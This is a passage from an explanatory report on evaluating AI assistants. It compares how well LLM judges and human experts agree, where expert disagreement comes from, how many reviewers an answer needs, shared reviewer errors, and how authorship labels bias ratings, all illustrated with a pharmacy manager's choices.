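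Whether 61% is a poor result depends on how often the experts agree with one another. In *LitReview Arena*, two experts agreed in 86% of comparisons, so the judge was clearly worse than another expert would have been. If the experts had agreed in only 62%, no judge could have been expected to do much better than 61%.

Other studies report both figures. In *GDPval*, experts and an automated grader compared AI work with human work on the same tasks. In *PRBench*, two experts and three LLM judges decided whether answers to 101 questions met each criterion. *InsightPro* compared five models' ratings of 72 research ideas with those of three experts, who did not know which system had produced each idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, could tell which one experienced researchers preferred.

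| Study | Measure | LLM judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Agreement on the more useful draft | 61% | 86% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement, with half credit for some ties | 66% | 71% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Liu and colleagues | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Baig and colleagues | Agreement on the preferred proposal | 60% | 77% (estimated) |

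The rows use different measures, and a kappa of 0.60 is not the same as 60% agreement, so the figures are best compared within each row. Two judges agreed with the experts as much as the experts agreed with each other, one came close, and two fell well short.

Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built their tasks from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. These professionals had an average of 14 years of experience. The automated grader covered a public set of 220 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and the average task would take a professional about nine and a half hours. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, any accompanying files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their rankings.

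A verdict for the AI counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a verdict for the human as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Two graders who tossed coins would reach 50%. The experts' 71% is about 21 percentage points above that level, and the automated grader's 66% is about 16 points above it, or roughly three-quarters of the experts' margin.

The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code, displayed some fonts incorrectly and processed sounds other than speech poorly. The researchers left out 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons, so the 66% applies only to tasks the grader could handle. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, both between experts and between experts and the grader, because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. A grader may therefore agree with experts less often as models improve. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental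 tool and still recommends human experts.

The judges in *PRBench* had the narrower task of deciding whether an answer met each criterion on a list. For each question, a professional had written 10 to 30 criteria and given each a positive or negative weight, much as in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Agreement with experts on whether an answer met the criteria doesn't show that the criteria cover everything important, although independent experts endorsed 93.9% of them.

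Agreement also varied by judge. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both reached a kappa of about 0.60, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. The experts scored slightly higher than every judge on macro F1, another measure of agreement, so the judges' tiny lead in kappa shouldn't be given much weight.

In *InsightPro*, the strongest of the five judges, GPT-6 Astra, reached a correlation of 0.59, and the weakest, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. GPT-6 Astra had also generated all 72 ideas, so this sample can't show whether it would favour its own ideas over another model's. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency, since it would have been the same if the judge had added a full point to every rating. That is acceptable for someone picking out the best ideas, but not for a pharmacy manager who needs to know how many answers are good enough to send.

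*TASTE* is a harder test of judgment because no list of criteria settles which research proposal is better. The researchers who supplied the labels discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels they held with "strong" confidence. This makes the test less noisy, but it probably also raises human agreement above what it would be on an unfiltered set of proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

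Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, but the test had only 92 pairs, so that figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Guessing would score 50%, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance.

### One judge, five medical tasks

Buckley and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a judge's performance depends on the task. They collected 9,217 scores that physicians in earlier studies had given to clinical answers written by clinicians or AI models. Eight unmodified models then scored the answers using the original rubrics. The researchers also trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on the physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task.

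| Task | Best unmodified model | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 87% (GPT-5 and two others) | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point rubric | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61% | 67% |
| Decisions about managing patients | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 80% | 95% |
| Quality of consultation notes | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 81% | 77% |
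| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91% | 88% |

No unmodified model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best judge on three, but it agreed with the physicians on only 28% of the answers in the diagnostic reasoning task. Testing it on consultation notes would not have revealed this low agreement.

Claude's strictness also varied. It gave the diagnoses for published cases an average of 71% of the available marks, while the physicians gave 88%. On emergency cases, Claude gave 82% and the physicians gave 78%. The pharmacy could face the same problem if its judge were too strict about drug interactions but too lenient about pregnancy. Adding a fixed number of points to every score would then make the scores more accurate for one type of query and less accurate for the other.

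The percentages rest on a fairly lenient definition of agreement. For the two sets of diagnoses, a judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on a five-point scale. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would agree with every physician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. On the diagnostic reasoning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly higher percentage agreement than the physicians, but it scored well below them on a version of kappa that penalises larger differences more heavily (0.80 against 0.92).

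The judges had another small advantage. The researchers compared each judge with the physicians' reconciled or average score where one existed, but compared the physicians with one another individually. An average is easier to match because it contains less random error than one person's score. For example, if three experts correlate at 0.57 with one another, a fourth expert of the same quality should correlate at about 0.67 with their average. A judge that reached only 0.59 with that average would seem as good as the experts but be worse.

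Training on physicians' scores made PrecepTron agree with the physicians more often than its base model did on every task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on consultation notes it reduced agreement from 76% to 67%.

### Matching experts and being right

An automated judge that matches the experts perfectly will also repeat their mistakes. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians whose scores it learned from. In one case, it gave full marks to three possible diagnoses for a woman with a racing heart: an overactive thyroid and two disturbances of heart rhythm. She had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, caused by treatment for one of those rhythm disturbances. The researchers call the judgment borderline and suggest that it may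 reflect the physicians' leniency.

A judge can apply a rubric exactly as a physician would and still not measure whether the model reasoned about the patient, because the rubric itself can be flawed. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and had PrecepTron score its answers. On four of five patient-management questions, GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the maximum score within the first 50 tokens of the case, or about 40 words. In one example, it had seen the question and little more than that the patient was a 50-year-old woman with alcoholic cirrhosis, a liver disease. The researchers suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses and that some questions give away key details.

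Two raters can agree with an expert equally often but make different kinds of error. Suppose two pharmacists disagree on 20 of 100 answers, nearly always about whether a minor omission matters. An LLM judge also disagrees with each of them on 20, but it accepts all five answers that recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, which both pharmacists reject. The judge's agreement rate is as good as a third pharmacist's, but it would be reckless to rely on the judge. A manager deciding whether to use it should read the answers on which it and the pharmacists disagree, starting with those that the judge accepted and a pharmacist rejected.

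### Ranking assistants and checking single answers

The accuracy an automated judge needs depends on whether the manager wants to choose between assistants or check individual answers. System-level agreement means that the judge and the experts rank the assistants in the same order, while instance-level agreement means that they give the same verdicts on individual answers. A judge can have high system-level agreement and low instance-level agreement, or the reverse.

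Suppose the pharmacists accept 80 of 100 answers from assistant X and 60 of 100 from assistant Y. A judge that gets a random quarter of its verdicts wrong would, on average, accept 65 of X's answers (60 of the 80 good ones and 5 of the 20 bad ones) and 55 of Y's. It would still rank X first, although the gap would shrink from 20 answers to 10. With enough queries, it would almost always pick the better assistant. But with one verdict in four wrong, it would be too unreliable for deciding whether a particular draft is safe to send.

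Suppose a second judge agrees with the pharmacists on all of X's answers but overrates Y's long ones, wrongly accepting 30 of the 40 that the pharmacists rejected. It accepts 80 of X's answers and 90 of Y's, so it chooses the wrong assistant. Yet it agrees with the pharmacists on 170 of the 200 answers, or 85%, compared with 75% for the first judge. The direction of a judge's errors can therefore matter more than their number when the goal is to choose an assistant.

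In *LitReview Arena*, the automated judge agreed with the experts on only 61% of single comparisons, but it ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as they did. The rank correlation, calculated from the published ratings, is about 0.97. Adding the human drafts lowers it to about 0.64. The paper's own figure is 0.47, perhaps because the researchers used only the 500 sampled comparisons. The judge would have been a good guide to which AI system the experts liked best, but a very poor guide to whether they thought any of the systems wrote better than a person.

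PrecepTron is a more encouraging example. It reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new scores from physicians, including the finding that GPT-4 did at least as well as physicians who used conventional resources on diagnostic reasoning. On that task, PrecepTron agreed with the scores physicians had given on only 61% of individual answers, but its errors evidently didn't favour either group enough to change the result.

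A pharmacy manager could therefore use an imperfect judge to compare two versions of an assistant, provided she has checked that it doesn't favour either one's style. With a sample of pharmacists' verdicts, she could also correct the judge's average error, but she couldn't identify which of its verdicts on the unsampled answers were wrong. If the assistant's drafts go straight to patients, she needs to know how often the judge misses a dangerous one, which none of the overall agreement figures in these studies measure.

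## How far can experts' verdicts be relied on?

Physicians who grade the same medical answer often reach different verdicts. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians decided whether each answer met a written criterion, and their agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. HealthBench's developers called this disagreement "inherent in the exercise". A pharmacy manager who plans to rely on two pharmacists' verdicts needs to know whether that is true, and whether more reviewers or more senior ones would reduce the disagreement.

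Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one of only 34 criteria. 94% of cases had exactly two reviewers, and the reviewers disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

That means they agreed in 77.5%, which is above the top of HealthBench's range. HealthBench's range is probably lower because it reflects macro F1, which gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. Macro F1 between physicians ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Raw agreement is higher because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Kappa is only about 0.37, almost the same as the 0.38 for the two hypothetical pharmacists.

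### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the verdicts (how spread out they are) among its possible sources. They attribute 2.4% of the variance to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, which leaves 81.8% unexplained.

The physician's 2.4% reflects differences in general leniency, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. A typical harsher-than-average physician might therefore mark 70% of criteria as met instead of 77%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A small panel can still be unlucky, as CLEVER's three doctors were, but replacing the strictest reviewer usually won't resolve the disagreement.

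The criterion's 15.8% mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others, and is little guide to where physicians disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement, the criterion accounted for 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but the effect was small. Better wording is therefore worthwhile, but it probably won't remove most disagreements.

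The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement among physicians, because the model has no term for the answer itself. If one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly doesn't, they get different verdicts even when every physician agrees about both.

The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, which implies a variance within cases of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So roughly 60 of the 81.8 percentage points come from disagreement about particular answers, which is still by far the largest component, and roughly 20 come from differences between answers that both physicians recognised.

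Physicians' verdicts may differ partly because each physician consistently reacts to certain kinds of answers in a certain way, and partly because the same physician's judgment changes from day to day. HealthBench can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. CLEVER's doctors repeated about 83% of their verdicts after two weeks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked again at samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

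### Borderline answers and missing context

Reviewers can share a standard and still disagree on borderline answers, because each has to choose a cutoff for rejecting an answer. Suppose two pharmacists would rank ten answers in the same order from safest to most dangerous, but one rejects the worst three and the other the worst four. They agree on nine answers and disagree on the fourth worst. If most of the ten had been close to the cutoffs, they would have disagreed much more often, without either of them changing her cutoff.

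HealthBench's data fit this explanation. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts on the answer were favourable, and in 38.5% of cases where less than half were. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the verdicts of two physicians who disagree always average 50%. When Borgohain and Mariathas left the case in question out of the average, the relationship remained but explained only 3% of the variation. Their figures also show agreement about good answers more clearly than agreement about bad ones.

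Missing information also causes reviewers to disagree. Physicians had separately labelled 711 of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Reviewers disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out details, compared with 13.2% of cases without uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer.

Real medical uncertainty probably causes so little trouble because reviewers can agree on how an assistant should handle it. If few studies have tested a drug in pregnancy, two pharmacists can both accept an answer that says so. But pharmacists who agree about the pharmacology can still disagree about the assistant's job. Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" without naming the tablets. One pharmacist accepts a general warning, while the other rejects it because she thinks the assistant should have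 asked which tablets the patient takes.

Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison doesn't appear to adjust for the criteria, which may have been harder to apply to incomplete prompts. Still, the result suggests an easy step for the manager, who can't add details to her patients' queries. She can tell the pharmacists in advance whether an assistant must ask for a missing detail or may answer conditionally.

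### Reviewers near the topic and reviewers who wrote the question

Borgohain and Mariathas did not find that specialists agreed more often within their own field. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied the question more directly at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They used long AI-written reports that answered computer science research questions and included citations. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the reports for coverage, relevance and two aspects of their citations.

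The researchers hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. In the first part of the study, annotators received questions at random. For each, they read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Two annotators judged each of the 200 questions, which gave 600 comparisons between pairs of reports.

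The two annotators gave the same result in 55.0% of comparisons. This is a strict measure, because a tie from one annotator and a narrow win from the other count as a disagreement. The paper says that giving half credit for such pairs raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could have raised it to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement had involved a tie. If the researchers gave full credit instead, the annotators chose opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons, which is much less alarming than the overall disagreement rate of 45%.

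Agreement also depended on which systems the annotators were comparing. It was 73.1% for two systems of very different quality and 55.3% for the two best. Low agreement can therefore mean that the answers are about equally good, so a lower rate in one study than in another doesn't necessarily mean that its reviewers were less careful.

The annotators also valued different things. One annotator's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues found that the LLM judge agreed moderately with the annotators when ranking whole systems (a rank correlation of 0.40) but less on single comparisons (0.25).

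The next two parts of the study varied expertise. First, four annotators picked existing questions in or near their own fields. Then all five wrote new questions on topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. They also rated separate qualities of the reports, which raised the time per question to about 90 minutes.

| | Questions in or near the reviewer's field | Reviewer's own questions |
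|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 25 |
| Comparisons between reports | 60 | 75 |
| LLM judge agrees on overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Rank correlation with the judge on overall preference | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| LLM judge agrees on relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| LLM judge agrees on whether sources support the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a reviewer with general knowledge of the field more than a specialist. This is plausible, because a judge trained on a wide range of text may check for what most researchers would want from a report but miss what the few people working on a narrow problem would notice.

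The evidence is weak, though. The judge agreed with 39 of 60 overall preferences in one group and 43 of 75 in the other. Because the samples are so small, this difference of eight percentage points has a margin of error of at least 16 points in either direction. Besides expertise, the questions also changed between the two parts, a different system replaced one of the six, and the mathematician joined. On relevance, the judge agreed *more* often with the reviewers who had written the questions.

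A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise affects how reviewers respond to an LLM judge's verdict. The annotators returned to 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and saw the judge's reasons where these were available. They could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Annotators judging their own questions and those working near their field both kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Those working near their field switched more often, while those judging their own questions more often called the difference subjective.

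Nobody established who was right, so some of the switches may have been sensible corrections and others deference to a fluent explanation. A manager who wants an independent opinion should therefore have pharmacists record their own verdicts before they see the LLM judge's.

### Three levels of experience in one pharmacy study

In the pharmacotherapy study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three raters with very different amounts of experience each judged the physician's and the chatbot's answers to the same 70 queries. They were a doctor one year into residency (the "beginner"), another with four years of experience (the "advanced rater") and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years (the "expert").

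The three raters almost always preferred the same answer. The beginner chose the physician's answer for 69 of the 70 queries, the advanced rater for 68 and the expert for all 70. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.94.

This alpha depends on how the verdicts are recorded. The answers were labelled A and B in random order, so each letter won about half the time, and recording the verdicts as A or B gives the published alpha of 0.94. If the same verdicts are recorded as "physician" or "chatbot", nearly all of them are the same, and alpha falls to about zero, as kappa also does in such cases. Both values are correct, but 0.94 mainly shows that all three raters could recognize a large difference in quality. The study used an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, which made the difference easy to see.

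The raters agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors, with an alpha of 0.49.

| Rater | Experience | Chatbot answers with an error (of 70) | Physician answers with an error (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 32 | 4 |
| Advanced | 4 years | 23 | 5 |
| Expert | 23 years | 39 | 12 |

A manager who relied only on the beginner would have chosen the same source of answers as the expert, but would have put her own physicians' error rate at 6% of answers rather than the expert's 17%. The relative increase from the beginner's count to the expert's was largest for answers written by the expert's colleagues, so suspicion of machines alone does not explain his higher counts.

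Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an error, and the raters' comments showed that they sometimes counted missing information. Two other investigators picked out the most serious mistakes. The physicians' mistakes were all omissions, such as failing to mention the bleeding risk of combining aspirin with tinzaparin, a drug that prevents clots. The chatbot's mistakes included calling Actrapid, a brand of insulin, a painkiller. Any doctor should notice a false statement like that, but a doctor can notice an omission only by knowing what the answer should have included.

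The study can't show how much each additional year of experience helps, because it had only one rater per level and the advanced rater flagged fewer chatbot errors than the beginner did. All three raters were also authors of the paper and recognised almost every chatbot answer, so a shared dislike of chatbots could have contributed to their agreement about which answers they preferred. Such a dislike would not explain why the expert found three times as many errors as the beginner in the physicians' work. The pharmacy could sensibly have junior staff judge whether answers are clear and useful, and have senior pharmacists look for errors.

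### Who should write the criteria?

Expertise also affects what reviewers look for. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, lay people who had used such services, and GPT-4o to write criteria for judging an assistant's answers. Each wrote a first list after reading only the prompt and could add to it after reading three answers.

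The experts set the most specific criteria. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the fibre and protein. A lay user asked for high-fibre foods. GPT-4o's criterion was that the explanation should include possible substitutes, which an answer could meet by suggesting a worse cereal. Three of the five dietitians also wanted the assistant to ask a person trying to lose weight how much they hoped to lose and by when. Missing details of this sort divided HealthBench's physicians.

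Lay users cared more about layout, plain language and reasons. Those judging mathematics answers asked for diagrams, which none of the teachers did. GPT-4o's criteria mostly reused phrases from the prompt, but only its criteria covered whether an explanation suited the student's school year. Patients will read the pharmacy's answers, so the manager has good reason to ask a few of them what they find confusing, even though they can't judge the doses.

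After reading the answers, experts added criteria about formatting and about information they noticed was missing. Szymanski and colleagues point out that this may be learning or overfitting to the particular answers. If one assistant mentions drinking enough water, an expert may add hydration to the criteria, and another assistant then loses a point for leaving it out. The manager should have her pharmacists write the main criteria before they see any answers, and apply any later additions to every assistant.

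Experts don't necessarily write the best rubrics. Hwang and colleagues had annotators rank three rubrics for each of 25 questions: one from human experts, one from a model working from memory, and one from a model that had pooled points from many generated reports. The pooled rubric won 70% of its comparisons and the human one 28%. However, the instructions defined quality largely as coverage, which favours the most complete rubric. A complete rubric is useful, but the ranking doesn't show that it would help a reviewer catch more errors.

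Experts may also ask more of an answer than they would provide themselves. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria from physicians. Other physicians answered 285 of these cases, and a third group judged that their answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten per case. The researchers had deliberately kept cases that AI models did poorly on, and many of the physicians who wrote or graded the answers were still in training. Even so, a competent doctor's answer may miss two-thirds of an expert's criteria. The manager should find out what her own pharmacists score before she fails an assistant for scoring 50%.

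### How many reviewers does an answer need?

If reviewers' errors are random and independent, averaging their scores will cancel some of them out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the reliability of one reviewer, measured by the intraclass correlation. Averaging the reviewers' scores preserves the real differences between answers but divides the variance of the random errors by k.

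In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists scored 140 texts that inform patients about the risks and benefits of a drug treatment. Half came from the patients' physicians and half from DeepSeek-V4-pro, and the raters did not know which was which. The reliability of the raters' average score ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 across the 13 items on the form.

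Suppose the manager wants a reliability of 0.80 on the worst item. Three reviewers together had a reliability of 0.53, so one alone would have 0.53 / (3 − 2 × 0.53), or about 0.27. With that value, the formula gives 0.43 for two reviewers, 0.65 for five and 0.80 for eleven. On the best item, one rheumatologist would have reached 0.94.

Having eleven specialists review each answer is impractical for a pharmacy, and the number is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the worst item is consistent with anything from about 7 to 23 reviewers. It would make more sense to find out why reviewers disagree about that item and rewrite it. For items that reviewers already judge consistently, a second opinion adds little, and the time would be better spent on more queries.

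The formula also assumes that one reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's and don't carry over from answer to answer in a way that affects the whole comparison. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for the same people rating many items raised the ideal number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset, and from 9 to 20 in another that used separate groups of raters for separate batches. An expert panel judging medical facts should need fewer raters, but the reason for the increase still applies, because a pharmacist who is strict about missing warnings will be strict about them in every answer she reads.

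### An error that every reviewer shares

Averaging can't remove an error that all the reviewers make. If three pharmacists learned the same outdated maximum dose in the same course, they will all reject a correct answer, and their agreement will be high even though they are wrong. Adding eight more pharmacists from that course would make the result more precise without making it more accurate.

The study of consent texts has a similar problem. The DeepSeek texts received a median overall score of 60, against 50 for the physicians' texts. The three rheumatologists gave the two groups nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the patient's record, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Two other physicians then checked each clinical statement against the record, with a third to settle disputes. They found unsupported claims about the patient in 19 of the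 70 DeepSeek texts and in none of the physicians' texts.

The rheumatologists had the same records as the other two physicians, and had also completed two hours of training and practised on the form. The other two succeeded because they had a different task. The rheumatologists were giving an overall score for faithfulness, and the claims were medically plausible, so they had little reason to look them up. More raters working in the same way would probably have given the same reassuring result.

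### When the assistant knows more than the reviewer

An expert can also be wrong because the assistant is better at the task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The physicists who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions. It graded AI agents on whether their final numbers matched those in the solutions.

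GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the expert contributors, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. If the researchers had trusted the original solutions, they would have underrated the best system in the study. Extra graders would not have helped, because they would all have used the same faulty solutions.

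Checking only the answers on which an agent and an expert disagree misses any mistake that both made. Such shared mistakes are possible here, since some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

*OpenProblemBench* covers 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, for which no answer key exists. Other models score the solutions, but *OpenProblemBench* (2026) says that experts still need to establish whether they are correct and new. It also recommends formal proofs and repeated calculations. An assistant's advice to a patient is harder to verify in these ways, although a pharmacist can recalculate a dose.

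In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) organised a more demanding review by mathematicians. They gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never been published. They then recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, and replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees judged each of the 39 proofs during a two-day meeting. The referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. Another expert had already reviewed each human solution, which reduced the risk of relying on a faulty one.

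The referees often found that the AI proofs treated routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the results the proofs relied on. A reviewer who skims such a proof or doesn't open the cited papers may rate it too highly. A reviewer who only compares a proof with the human solution can undervalue it. One system solved a probability problem by a new route that impressed the referees, but its proof might have failed a checklist based on the human one.

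*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that reading a wrong proof carefully takes a lot of time, and that First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, made that burden part of the evaluation.

Reviewers also need the original documents. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an early objection to one of ten proofs that OpenAI had published. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable given the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it after checking the typeset page because it did not apply to the real one. For another proof, reviewers found no error but could not fully check some steps. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this result as "verification incomplete" so that nobody mistakes it for approval.

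The physicians in the pharmacotherapy study typically took between 30 minutes and two hours to answer a query. If checking an assistant's answer properly takes half an hour, the pharmacy's two pharmacists will need a combined 100 hours to each check 100 answers. The manager could limit full checks to answers where an error would be dangerous, but she shouldn't ask the pharmacists to judge an answer about drug interactions in 45 seconds.

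The pharmacists should have the patient's full query, current prescribing references and any sources the assistant cited. The form should let them mark an answer as "not checked" instead of forcing them to accept or reject it. They should be able to revise a verdict after consulting the references, as long as they give a reason that a colleague can check, such as "the current guideline allows this dose" rather than "the assistant's explanation was convincing".

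Pharmacists should also reconsider some of the answers they accepted. If they reconsider only the answers they rejected, every correction will favour the assistant.

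## What does blinding remove, and does it hold?

Blinding is meant to keep a reviewer's feelings about the source of an answer from affecting her verdict. A pharmacist who worries that chatbots will replace her may mark their answers down, while a colleague who enjoys new technology may forgive their mistakes. Another may favor ChatGPT because she pays for it at home. A junior pharmacist may accept a doubtful answer to please a manager who has told everyone how much she hopes the assistant will work.

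Blinding can't prevent this last problem if every answer in the study comes from the assistant, because the junior pharmacist can please her manager by accepting more answers. Mixing in pharmacists' answers would prevent this, as long as reviewers can't tell them from the assistant's.

### The same text with different labels

Researchers can measure how much the stated source matters by showing readers the same text and telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 65 health questions from a Reddit forum. Each of 1,454 people in the United States read one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated it. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used advice to a friend who might be facing a breakup,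 half written by people and half by GPT-4. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports a similar experiment with short stories.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote the other in the same style. Some readers saw correct authorship labels, some saw the labels swapped, and some saw none.

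| Text | Measure | With an AI label | With a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's health answers (Ruben and colleagues) | Quality, 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 4.19 |
| Physicians' health answers (Ruben and colleagues) | Quality, 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| GPT-4's advice (Festor and colleagues, first experiment) | Quality, 1 to 5 | 3.91 | 4.13 |
| People's advice (Festor and colleagues, first experiment) | Quality, 1 to 5 | 3.52 | 3.64 |
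| Short stories (*Know Your Author*) | Average of several ratings | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4's literary passages (Haverals and Martin) | How often readers chose them | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Ratings were higher with the human label in every row, but some of these differences could be due to chance. The label had no statistically significant effect on quality ratings in the short-story experiment or in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues. The short-story experiment had only about 250 readers, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, with 500 people, quality averaged 3.60 with the AI label and 3.91 with the human one. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* also describes nine studies with 6,282 participants in total. Participants found the same AI-written replies more empathic and supportive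 when they thought a person had written them.

The label seems to change ratings by about a tenth to a third of a point on a five-point scale. Even that range is uncertain, because Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their checks, one of which was remembering who had supposedly written the answer. That left 978 people who had been told "physician" and 476 who had been told "chatbot". If the groups were the same size at the start, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot group, and those who remained may not have been comparable with the physician group.

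An effect of this size won't reverse a large difference in quality, but it can change the result of a close comparison. ChatGPT's health answers scored 3.94 even with the chatbot label, while the physicians' answers scored 3.22 with the physician label. Without labels, readers chose GPT-4's literary passages 55.3% of the time, a small but significant preference. With the true labels, the figure fell to 47.8%, which is not significantly different from 50%.

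Labels can affect LLM judges even more. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 models, which chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time with the true labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped. The manager should remove the names from anything she gives to an LLM judge. Asking the judge for its reasons may not reveal the label's effect. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study in which judges preferred answers labelled as human or expert but didn't mention the label in their justifications.

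These experiments provide little evidence about brand loyalty. Haverals and Martin's labels named both GPT-4 and Queneau, so fame could have contributed to the effect, although the models showed a similar bias when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". To measure brand loyalty, a study would have to show all reviewers the same answer, labeled as ChatGPT's for some and as Claude's for others.

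Knowing the source doesn't always lower trust in AI text. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts to 69 readers trained in machine learning. People had written some of the abstracts, and an LLM had generated or edited the others. Half the readers knew the source of each abstract, and the others had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the human abstracts was 0.38 among those guessing and 0.78 among those who knew. For fully generated abstracts, it was 0.51 and 0.54. Knowing the source raised average trust in all three kinds of abstract, but the generated ones went from most trusted to least trusted. With so few readers, the change in order may be due to chance. The readers who had to guess were also looking for signs of AI, which may have made them more suspicious than an ordinary blinded reviewer.

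### A hospital study that found no difference

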